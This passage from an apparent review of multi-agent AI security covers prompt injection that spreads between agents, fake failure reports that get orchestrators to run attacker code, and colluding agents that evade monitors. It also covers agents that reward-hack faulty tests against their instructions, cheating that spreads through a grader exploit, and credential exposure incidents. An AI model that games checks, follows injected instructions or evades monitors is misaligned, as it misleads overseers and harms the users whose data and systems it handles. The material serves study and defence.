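Replacing signatures can disrupt other parts of a system. In ATI, an agent's identifier is the hash of its public key, so a new key gives the agent a new identifier, which partners have to link to the agent's earlier record. A DID can stay the same when its keys change, but the owner has to authorize the change with an existing key. The owner should therefore change keys before anyone can forge the old key's signatures.

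AP2 also requires that signing the same checkout twice give different signatures. Otherwise, somebody who sees only the checkout's hash could compare it with a prepared list and work out what the shop bought. Any replacement type of signature has to preserve this property. Old mandates may also lose their value as evidence, because once a type of signature is broken, a forger can create a mandate with any date on it. Banks and couriers will also have to stop accepting the old signatures, or a forger could keep using them after every honest agent had switched.

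## Experiments on agents that mislead one another, 2024 to 2026

Stronger signatures make it harder to fake who sent a message, but a genuine message can still do harm. For example, a supplier might email the shop a price list that contains a sentence meant for AI agents. The purchasing agent takes the sentence for an instruction and repeats it in its next message to the courier's dispatch agent. The signature on that message is valid because the shop's agent wrote it, but the dispatch agent cannot tell from the signature that the sentence came from the supplier.

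A language model's output doesn't mark which words came from its owner and which came from an email. The dispatch agent also has more reason to act on the supplier's sentence when it comes from a regular customer than if the supplier had written to it directly. The purchasing agent has become a confused deputy, misusing the authority that the shop's reputation gives it.

### Eleven threats

Researchers introduced the term *multi-agent security* for the study of such problems at a 2023 workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, according to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. The field covers threats that arise or grow because agents interact, the defences against them, and how much those defences reduce performance. The 2025 taxonomy lists eleven threats, and its compilers call it incomplete.

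| Threat | What happens |
|---|---|
| Privacy leaks and disinformation | An agent gives private information to the wrong party or passes on falsehoods |
| Secret collusion | Agents hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text |
| Adversarial stealth | Harmful behaviour stays hidden, for example until something triggers it |
| Exploitation | Agents with more data or computing power take advantage of others |
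| Swarm attacks | Many weak agents overwhelm a target together |
| Heterogeneous attacks | An attacker divides a harmful job among models that would each refuse it or fail at it |
| Attacks on oversight | Agents evade or subvert the agents that supervise them |
| Emergence | Harmful behaviour arises from interaction alone, without an attacker |
| Cascades | A failure in one agent spreads to others |
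| Conflict and social dilemmas | Agents that pursue separate goals leave everyone worse off |
| Threats to society | Agents manipulate people on a large scale |

As an example of heterogeneous attacks, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones and others. It combined Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards no longer worked. Each model alone produced the vulnerable code the researchers wanted in less than 3% of attempts, but together they produced it in 43%. Testing each model separately would therefore have missed most of the danger.

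### Instructions that copy themselves

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested whether an instruction hidden in a document could spread from the agent that reads it to other agents. In their simulation, one agent read an email, a PDF or a web page and passed its results to others, such as a summariser, an editor and a writer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers paired 120 user requests with three kinds of attack (scams, manipulated content and malware). They also tested data theft, which required compromising at least three agents with different roles.

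The researchers compared self-copying instructions, which made each agent repeat them, with non-copying ones. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, the non-copying instructions rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying instructions could reach the whole chain, though their success rate was about 20% lower than when all agents shared the full history. With a shared history and more than three agents, the non-copying instructions were somewhat better at stealing data, probably because the agents had less to do at each step.

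Overall, GPT-4o resisted the infection less well than the older GPT-3.5. It was better at recognising attacks, but when it did follow one, it copied the instruction more accurately and carried out the harmful task more reliably. A more capable model can therefore be more dangerous when it passes an attack on to other agents.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a small town in which agents talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. If each agent talks to one other per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so reaching all ten agents in a town takes at least four turns. It took 4.7 on average. With 50 agents, the minimum is six turns, and the infection took about eleven. The agents recalled only the three memories that scored highest for importance, recency and relevance. A language model rated the importance, and the infection lasted because it also manipulated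 this rating. Without that manipulation, it died out after about three turns.

### Unsafe code from well-behaved agents

Lee and Tiwari's attack took over one agent after another, but *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that an outsider can misuse a team even when every agent behaves as designed. A team usually has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and relies on their status reports. If an agent reports that a step has failed, the orchestrator looks for another way to complete it. The researchers made web pages and files with content that resembled these failure reports. The agent that read the content passed it on to the orchestrator, which then had another agent run the attacker's code.

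Researchers tested three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with four models from OpenAI and Google, running each variant ten times. A malicious web page led the systems to run harmful code in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged over models. Older forms of prompt injection worked at most 1% of the time. GPT-4o never ran the code when a user asked for it directly, and refused outright in 72% of cases. When the request came through the web page, teams built on GPT-4o ran the code in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the framework and its orchestrator.

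In several runs, the agent that wrote the code recognised that it was malicious and put a warning in it. The agent then reported success to the orchestrator, which acted on that report and ordered it to run the code. A courier could have the same problem if its robot logged a warm compartment but sent the dispatch agent only "completed".

### Resistance at the price of cooperation

The obvious response is to make agents more suspicious. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the benefits and drawbacks of doing so in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one agent a malicious instruction. The attack counted as successful if the agents had the laboratory's robot start a reaction that would cause an explosion.

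The researchers tried adding safety instructions to every agent's prompt or giving every agent a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious message. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses or is wary, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the message from spreading. Each row of the table covers 180 simulations, 36 with each of five OpenAI models.

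| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Explosions in 180 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 42 |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 30 |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 23 |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 22 |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 18 |

All four defences helped on average, but the differences among the best three were small. Results also depended on the model. GPT-4o mini avoided an explosion in half of its runs both without a defence and with the passive vaccine, and in 86% with the active vaccine.

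Peigné and colleagues measured cooperation by giving agents unusual but harmless requests in 5,400 trials. With some models, the agents that resisted attacks best also refused more of these requests. A dispatch agent trained to distrust odd messages might refuse another firm's request to send the robot to the side gate when the back door is blocked.

The researchers call this a potential trade-off, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. They measured cooperation in a separate experiment, in which single agents received the defence after a conversation, and assumed that agents that had it from the start would behave the same way.

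### Cheating without an attacker

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that nobody had attacked. They received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Some agents still wrote code that gave the wrong answer to pass the test. Cheating on a task to pass an automated check is called *reward hacking*. A courier company could encourage similar cheating by paying drivers for every delivery that comes with a photograph of a door, since a driver could take the photograph without leaving the parcel.

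Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and fixed the design, sample size and analysis of each before it began. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it played, and more than a third of that total is repeat counts. About 80% of the total used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the results below are for that model unless stated otherwise.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams of 4 and 16 could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. In the first round, 33% of agents in teams cheated, even though this record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.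 When agents in teams had an empty record and did not receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Further experiments changed what agents saw, one item at a time.

| Change | Share cheating without it | Share cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record | 44% | 96% |
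| The same, with gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| The same, with gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note that the test was faulty, with gpt-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| A teammate's warning in the chat, cheat not marked as accepted | 64% | 21% |

The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone because these agents had received the sentence about acceptance.

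Rejecting the cheat did not remove its influence. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Agents that then saw these cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, still cheated in 59 of 172 cases. Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted anything. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat unlabeled, and 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted. The warning's placement also mattered, as a note in the record above the honest agent's own code made almost no difference.

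Cheating could carry over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then received a second problem with an empty record, and 70% cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on seeing the earlier conversation.

Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and notes that another team found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

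### What caused the cheating

The strongest evidence about cause comes from the experiments where Vaid wrote the record and changed only one thing in it. If two groups of agents have the same model, the same problem and the same cheat in view, and only the word "accepted" differs, then any difference in their behaviour beyond chance must come from that word. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The label may act as permission, and many agents did mention the acceptance in their written reasoning. The cheat also gives agents working code for a test that honest code cannot pass. Both seem to play a part, since the label changed the results a great deal, but many agents also copied rejected cheats.

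The comparison of 94% with 4% is more striking but is weaker evidence of causation, because live agents wrote the record in those teams. Some problems may have tempted every agent to cheat, so agents working on them would have been more likely both to see a teammate's cheating and to cheat themselves. The experiments with planted records avoid this problem and still found a large effect.

The largest experiment, which placed agents in 12 networks of 256, requires more caution. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the live agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But Vaid assigned cheating neighbours at random only for the agents next to the planted cheater.

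On the first of two problems, where the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of live agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later. Only six of the 191 live agents in each network, about 3%, could see the planted cheat at first, so most of the early cheating must have had another cause. A further experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail can lead agents to cheat. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. On the second problem, no live agent cheated in 3,055 submissions, although a planted agent was cheating there too.

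Neighbours probably did influence one another, since seeing a cheat strongly affected agents in the controlled experiments. The networks do not show how much of the gap between 44% and 2% this influence explains, and the evidence that cheating spreads through a large group comes from a single programming problem. On that problem, cheating stood at 12% after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% without them.

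Paglieri and colleagues observed cheating spread through a group of 100 research agents, although the researchers had not planted it. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one found a way to deceive the automatic grader. It shared the method in the group's library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. About 24% of the agents objected, for example by auditing the false proofs and filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the others.

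### Agreement among language models

A team with some unreliable members might still agree on one answer if the others outvote them. For ordinary computers, a procedure for reaching agreement exists when fewer than a third of the members are faulty, a limit known as the Byzantine bound. Three studies from 2026 tested language models in place of the computers.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50, with no reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent proposed a number, gave its reasons and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if all honest agents held the same number, one of them had started with that number, and two thirds of the group voted to stop within 50 rounds.

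Even in groups with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. When no agents were faulty, a prompt saying that some might be reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding one saboteur to eight honest agents lowered the success rate sharply. The groups that failed mostly ran out of time and seldom agreed on a wrong number. The saboteurs had to send every agent the same message, which made them weaker than the traitors in the Byzantine generals problem.

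*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) compares a similar game directly with the classical results. The experiment used 15 honest agents running on a small Llama model. By the one-third rule, there is an algorithm that lets 15 honest members reach agreement despite up to seven faulty ones. With six faulty agents, the honest agents did not reach agreement in any of 30 runs of different lengths.

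This is consistent with the theorem, under which a suitable procedure exists but not every way of choosing numbers has to succeed. The agents were prompted to move towards the others' proposals. Anand and Pappas then put a simple filter in front of each agent that sorted the incoming numbers and discarded the highest and lowest. The filter is closely related to the rule the five robots in the cold store used. They also tested the filter with the wrong setting, discarding six values at each end when there were fewer than six faulty agents.

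| Faulty agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the pattern was the same in the other tests on fully connected groups. The filter even worked with more faulty agents than the bound allows. Anand and Pappas explain that these agents did not know about the filter and pushed towards the ends of the scale, where it removes proposals automatically. A cleverer opponent would stay within the range of the honest proposals.

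The filter works only if the messages can be sorted, which is easy with temperatures and prices but not with plans or explanations. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, each agent therefore scored its neighbours' answers, dropped up to a fixed number of those that scored below its own, and revised its answer using the rest. An earlier method relied on each agent's stated confidence, which a dishonest agent can set to the maximum.

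The test groups had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. On 100 mathematics problems, the majority answer of the honest agents was right in 78% to 79% of cases with the new method and 38% to 49% with the earlier one. Most of this gain came from preventing the loss of accuracy seen with the earlier method, as the average agent using the new method was right about as often at the end as at the start. The new method needs two extra model calls per agent in every round, so seven agents make 49 calls over three rounds instead of seven.

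The accompanying proof shows that each agent keeps only answers that score at least as well as the worst answer from a reliable agent. But the scores come from the agent's own language model, so the agent can keep a wrong but persuasive answer.

### Defences and their cost

Some defences are meant to keep instructions separate from data. Lee and Tiwari tested *tagging*, which puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiver knows it did not come from the user. Tagging alone reduced the attacks' success by only 5%. Marking text from other agents with a special symbol stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after Lee and Tiwari adapted their attack to it. Tagging and marking together stopped all attacks, and tagging combined with an instruction never to change the user's request let 3% through. However, the attacks against tagging were all written by hand,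 and Lee and Tiwari note that automatically generated ones can get past such defences.

A stricter form of separation uses two language models. One reads the untrusted text and cannot act, and the other acts on what the first passes to it. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a test framework for teams of agents, compared this design with three others: security instructions in the prompt, a monitor that judges each action separately, and a "guardian" agent that also remembers earlier actions. The table shows results for teams that fixed several software faults at once, where either an attacker controlled one agent or two agents secretly worked together.

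| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, one compromised agent | Attacks that succeeded, two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security instructions | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% |
| Two models | 48% | 24% |

Only the monitor and the guardian made a clear difference, and only against a single compromised agent. Colluding agents can divide the harm into actions that each look innocent, so a judge that reviews one action at a time can easily miss it. The defences ranked differently in tests where users asked browsing agents to do something harmful. There, security instructions worked at least as well as any other defence, reducing the success rate of harmful requests from 36% to 7%.

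The two-model design reduced the share of software problems solved by 9.2 percentage points, with or without an attack, because the first model's summaries left out useful information. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and completed about as many tasks as before. Making the monitor less strict removed these false alarms but raised the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

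A monitor can also limit what an agent does after it has read untrusted text, because it checks the action, not the text. Another way to limit the agent is to fix its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Hagag and colleagues report that work on defending teams of agents has concentrated on such designs. Before opening any quotes, the purchasing agent would decide to read three and book the cheapest. A supplier's email could then influence the price the agent compares but could not add a payment to the plan. The agent also could not respond to a useful unexpected offer, such as two deliveries for the price of one.

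*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents and found that combining four defences built into the system's architecture reduced the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. At the lower rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

Restricting the form of messages removes more of the opportunity to mislead. In Anand and Pappas's game, an agent could send only a whole number between 0 and 50, so it could not send an instruction. The number can still be false, as a temperature reading can. The restriction also prevents the free conversation that lets agents handle unforeseen cases, and none of these experiments measured how much useful work a team loses as a result. For the delivery, it would be sensible to put the price, time and temperature in fixed fields that software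 checks, and to keep free text for matters that cannot commit either firm to a payment.

Few of these experiments tested a defence against an attacker who had studied it. Lee and Tiwari's 76% comes from one of the exceptions, where researchers changed the attack after seeing the defence. Hagag and colleagues used fixed attacks and say that this probably makes the defences look better than they are. Anand and Pappas did not tell their faulty agents about the filter. The success rates are therefore best read as lower limits on what a determined attacker could achieve.

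### From simulated teams to deployed ones

The exact percentages are a poor guide to how deployed systems behave. Lee and Tiwari, Triedman and colleagues, and Peigné and colleagues all used models that were outdated by late 2026, and two of the tests of agreement used small models that were never among the most capable. Current models would probably agree on a number far more often. Testing newer models would not fully solve the problem, because results also vary among models of the same period. In Hagag and colleagues' browsing tests, single agents without a defence carried out between 0% and 27% of the harmful requests, depending on the model.

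How the team is arranged also matters. Placing one model, Qwen3-235B, under an orchestrator raised that rate from 17% to 36%. *Architecture matters for multi-agent security* describes tests of six models in which the safest arrangement for one environment was the riskiest for another. A system's performance on ordinary tasks also did not predict how easily someone could misuse it. A firm therefore cannot choose a safe design from published results and has to test the one it intends to use.

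Simulations can overstate or understate the risk. Every problem in Vaid's study contained a faulty test, so the results show how agents respond to such a test, not how often they encounter one. Fixed attacks make systems look safer than they are. A single research team also controlled each experiment, with no separate firms, contracts or money at stake. A courier's agent might be more careful with a stranger than with a teammate, or might give more weight to a message from a paying customer.

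The mechanisms seen in these experiments are more likely to carry over outside the laboratory than the measured rates, though evidence from there is still limited. Agents in several quite different set-ups acted on information from other agents without checking its source, and teams did things that their members refused to do alone. In one real case in 2026, bad behaviour seems to have spread among agents through a message board, but Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

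## What deployed agents use and what has gone wrong, 2025 to 2026

A firm that deploys an agent has to connect it to real accounts, and the credentials the firm chooses determine how much a thief or a misled agent can access. Most published measurements of these choices cover servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, because outsiders can find many of these servers in public code or on the open internet.

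### Static keys and open servers

Skverer's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025), a study by the security company Astrix, found that 53% of MCP servers rely on static keys and only 8.5% use OAuth. Later work still quotes these figures. Because GitHub shows only the first 1,000 results of a search, the team ran many narrow searches and sorted the results by popularity. It found 5,205 repositories and had a language model read each one's README file, which describes the software to its users.

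*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites this study as an analysis of 5,205 servers, but about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, which would leave roughly 3,600. For 26.4% of servers, the model detected a mention of credentials in the README but could not identify which kind. Skverer doubted the model's finding that 88% of servers need credentials. Nobody contacted a running server, so the study shows which credentials developers of popular projects told users to supply, not which ones agents used.

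Static keys are common partly because many services offer nothing else. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that when a service does not support OAuth, the user has to give the MCP server an API key, often through a configuration file. The company saw this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published a newer count, of running servers, in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 candidates from two search engines for internet-connected systems, sent each one MCP's opening request, and received valid replies from 7,973.

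| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The two samples measure different things, so they do not show that OAuth use rose from 8.5% to 30% in seven months. Skverer counted the credentials that a server needs to reach the service behind it, such as a key for a map service. Zhou and colleagues counted what the server requires from the agent. The earlier sample also includes servers that run on the user's own computer, where MCP's OAuth rules do not apply.

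*Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent figures, from 24 November 2026. Wang and colleagues contacted 1,000 servers drawn at random from MCP's official registry. When sent an opening request without credentials, 549 answered, 275 refused, and the rest were unreachable or gave no usable answer. The team was checking which versions of MCP the servers supported and did not try to use any tools, so some of the 549 may still ask for credentials when an agent tries to use one.

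*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Of 414 servers tested in July, 91.8% had no OAuth. The choice of servers strongly affects this result, because the tests left out those that had refused the first contact for lack of credentials. A server without OAuth may also still require a key. In one scan, 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, offered tools without requiring any credential. Three days later, 193 of the 464 were gone, so many of them were probably short-lived trials.

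A hosting company's default settings can affect how many servers require authentication. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached 76 servers, using data from June 2025. On the hosting platform Smithery, which puts its own login system in front of every server, 53 of 56 required authentication. Elsewhere, 10 of 20 did. Developers who care about security may also be more likely to choose such a platform, so the default may not explain the whole difference. The login also keeps outside researchers from checking whether a server's tool descriptions contain hidden instructions.

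### What security vendors' surveys can show

Security vendors have published several other counts, which differ widely. Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the internet and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools to anyone. In December 2025 Bitsight counted roughly 1,000 servers that had no authorization, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 servers by 6 May. Censys had started looking only on 24 April, so much of the increase may come from its scanners finding servers that already existed.

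Such surveys are good evidence that a weakness exists, and a careful scan gives a minimum number of exposed servers. But they don't reliably show how common the weakness is among agents at work, because a scan from outside doesn't reach a firm's internal network. They also seldom show what an intruder could get from an open server. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data.

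Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* reports that administrators can authorize three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot with a long-lived API key. The share of customers who do so could be much lower. Okta sells identity software, and Skverer promotes Astrix's products on the same page as the survey. Their figures may be accurate, but both companies benefit from alarming ones, so it is worth checking how they chose their samples.

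### Five practices that NIST warns against

NIST based its August 2026 post on public comments and conversations with the industry. The post describes five poor practices but doesn't estimate how common they are. NIST considers most of these practices old problems that agents make worse.

People share their passwords and keys with agents. NIST objects that nobody can then tell who carried out a transaction, which is a particular problem in finance and health care. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) gives examples from members of its working group. At private equity firms, AI assistants read confidential documents about planned mergers while logged in as partners. At insurance companies, agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters, and the logs recorded the decisions as the adjusters' own. The group does not name the firms, so outsiders cannot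 check these reports.

Developers also give agents keys that last for months or years, often because this is the fastest way to get a trial running. Anyone who holds an API key can use it, and it often gives access to everything a service offers. NIST adds that many agents exist only briefly, and their credentials should expire with them. Members of the OpenID Foundation group had seen tokens that lasted four months, while the group recommends minutes for most tasks. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched 10 million websites and found 1,748 exposed credentials, which often stayed there for months to years. The study covered ordinary websites, so it is evidence about keys in general rather than agents' keys.

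Modern tokens can still grant too much access. NIST considers it more dangerous to give broad access to an agent than to an employee, because the agent works faster and may try unexpected routes to its goal. It could delete a whole dataset along the way, or find a forgotten credential and use it to gain further rights.

Many people run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts. The agent can do whatever the user can, in the user's name, and the employer has no central record of which agents exist. NIST accepts that people will keep doing this because it is convenient, and recommends running such agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and programs they can reach.

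The fifth practice is relying too heavily on human approval. A person who gets constant requests learns to click "allow" without reading them, and the approval no longer shows that anyone agreed to the action. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending someone login notifications until the person accepts one. MCP also lets a server ask the user for information during a task, and a malicious server could use this to ask for a password. NIST describes having a person approve a plan once, in advance, as one way to reduce the number of requests.

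*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a similar dilemma with Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. Human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials kept it autonomous but increased the risk. Microsoft responded by moving control out of the model and into the software around it.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat application from Salesloft. Many firms had connected it to their customer records in Salesforce, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. In August 2025, Google's security researchers warned that someone was stealing data on a large scale through these connections.

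Salesloft later published a partial account, which The Hacker News (2025) and SecurityWeek quote. Between March and June 2025, an attacker had access to the company's GitHub account, downloaded material from several repositories and added a guest user. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services environment, took customers' tokens and used them to read the customers' data. By September, 22 companies had confirmed the breach affected them.

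According to SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), the attacker got from GitHub to Amazon using secrets that Salesloft kept in its GitHub account for installing software. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft itself had not explained how the attacker entered either system or why the company stored the tokens there.

This could happen without any failure in the customers' own systems. SpecterOps argues that by connecting Drift, they had made their Salesforce data depend on the security of Salesloft's cloud, and most had probably never thought of it that way. Thirty shops that rent the same purchasing agent would depend on its operator in the same way, because one break-in there could expose the courier accounts of all thirty.

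Google Cloud advised customers to cancel and replace every key and token connected with Drift and shorten the maximum length of Salesforce sessions. It also advised them to search for passwords and keys and replace any they found. The connection between Salesforce and Salesloft resumed on 7 September.

### An open server and an overly broad token

During their count, Zhou and colleagues found an MCP server that gave access to a company's customer database. The company had meant the server for internal use but had not set up authentication. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The researchers reported the problem to the company and had it added to the public list of software vulnerabilities. The fix is to require a login, which MCP already supported.

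A second case, also from 2025, involved an agent that used GitHub through MCP. According to Ganesan, someone posted an issue, a public comment on a software project, that contained instructions for AI agents. When a developer's agent read the issue, it opened the developer's private repositories and published their contents in a public one. Ganesan blames the agent's token, which covered every repository the developer could access. A token limited to the public project would have prevented the agent from reading the private code, although the agent would still have tried to follow the instructions.

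In another incident that year, an attacker published altered versions of Nx, a tool for software developers. The altered program collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 computers and used the victims' own AI tools to look for more. An agent that runs under its user's account can read the user's files, so whoever controls the agent can search them too.

### Which failures existing standards would have prevented

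Ganesan lists two more relevant incidents. In 2026, attackers put instructions in the titles of pull requests (proposed changes to a software project), and agents that automatically processed the requests leaked the projects' secrets. Shai-Hulud, a self-copying program active in 2025 and 2026, stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to insert itself into software those developers maintained. The remedies in the table are based on the causes of the incidents, not on tests.

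| Incident | Weakness | Existing remedy | What the remedy would not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open customer database | No authentication | A login | Misuse by someone with a valid login |
| Shai-Hulud | Long-lived tokens that worked from any machine | Short-lived credentials for an approved publishing system | Publishing from an approved system that is itself infected |
| Nx | Keys in files that any program could read | Keys in secure hardware | Requests from malicious software while it runs on the victim's computer |
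| Salesloft Drift | One supplier held usable tokens for many customers | Tokens tied to keys in secure hardware | Requests from inside the supplier's hacked systems |
| GitHub agent | A token for every repository | A token for one repository | The agent following a stranger's instructions |
| Pull-request titles | Secrets within the agent's reach | Keeping secrets out of the agent's environment | The agent following a stranger's instructions |

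Existing standards would probably have prevented the first incident and made the next three much harder to carry out. Using OAuth is not enough by itself, since the credentials stolen in the Salesloft Drift incident were OAuth tokens. Short-lived tokens would have helped only if the attacker could not also steal whatever Drift used to renew them.

In the last two incidents, someone misled an agent that had genuine credentials. Narrower permissions reduce the damage, but no identity standard specifies which instructions a language model should follow.

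Firms can also implement a good standard badly. Zhou and colleagues examined 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Of these servers, 96.6% had flaws in how new programs register themselves. Some of the 325 flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's account. The researchers could test only servers that allowed this automatic registration and were open to outsiders, so the result may not apply to the other 2,309 OAuth servers they counted.

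Ganesan proposes combining existing standards in a separate program that keeps an agent's keys in secure hardware. The agent's owner signs a list of permitted services and actions, and the software around the model, not the model, determines which website a signature is for. An agent lured to a false website would have no credential for it. The design is not yet fully built, and Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker who misleads the agent could still misuse the services on the owner's list.

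### A thousand agents with one owner

Large teams of agents already work together when one organisation controls all of them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team, whose proof Anthropic published in September, had a researcher to direct it and a purpose-built platform. The new team had only general tools, a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and some material from the earlier one.

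One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The lead divided the work, and the helpers asked it when a task was unclear. The system around them worked as follows:

- Each agent ran in its own sandbox on a separate virtual machine, without internet access. In earlier trials on one shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.
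- The only connection out of a sandbox led to a gateway. The gateway passed requests to the language model, to a shared store of files and to a shared database.
- Agents used the database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work, so that two of them did not prove the same statement.
- A classifier checked every command and file change before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.
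- Each agent worked on its own copy of the files and submitted finished proofs to a common version, where a grader checked them.

The first three questions that the shop and the courier face are simpler when one company owns all the agents. Anthropic started every agent and ran the gateway, so no agent had to prove its identity to a stranger. All the agents had the same principal and followed one set of rules. Anthropic could also read every log and stop any agent, as a shop could if it owned its courier.

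The other two questions, whether to believe a message and whether the work was done, were easier mainly because the task was mathematics, and a computer can check a proof completely, whoever wrote it. But even if the shop owned the courier's robot, it would still need a working thermometer to know whether the fish had stayed cold.

Having a single owner also does not protect agents from one another's mistakes. A false note in the shared database could mislead any helper that read it, and in the experiments on cheating, agents copied their teammates. Anthropic's agents had no internet access, so they could not receive instructions from a stranger's website, but a purchasing agent has to read what suppliers send.

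The hierarchy probably helped as well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, and the shop's agent and the courier's agent are peers of this kind. The two firms could put both agents behind one gateway only if one firm gave up control to the other, or if both trusted a third firm to run it.

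## Agreements and physical acts that distrustful agents can check, 2025 to 2026

The shop and the courier have no common owner who could put both agents behind one gateway. ARIA, the British research funder, is paying for tools that would let such agents make agreements and check them without an intermediary. Its Scaling Trust programme has a budget of £49.8 million and began with short exploratory projects in December 2025.

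ARIA starts from the observation that finding a partner, negotiating an agreement and enforcing it all take time and money. It expects AI agents to need much less of both. In one of its examples, a delivery van pays the residents of a street for its fumes. Today, two pence of pollution isn't worth a contract, so a council can only close the street to vehicles or leave it open. In another example, a lender's agent reads a customer's financial history, makes a decision and then proves that it has deleted the data.

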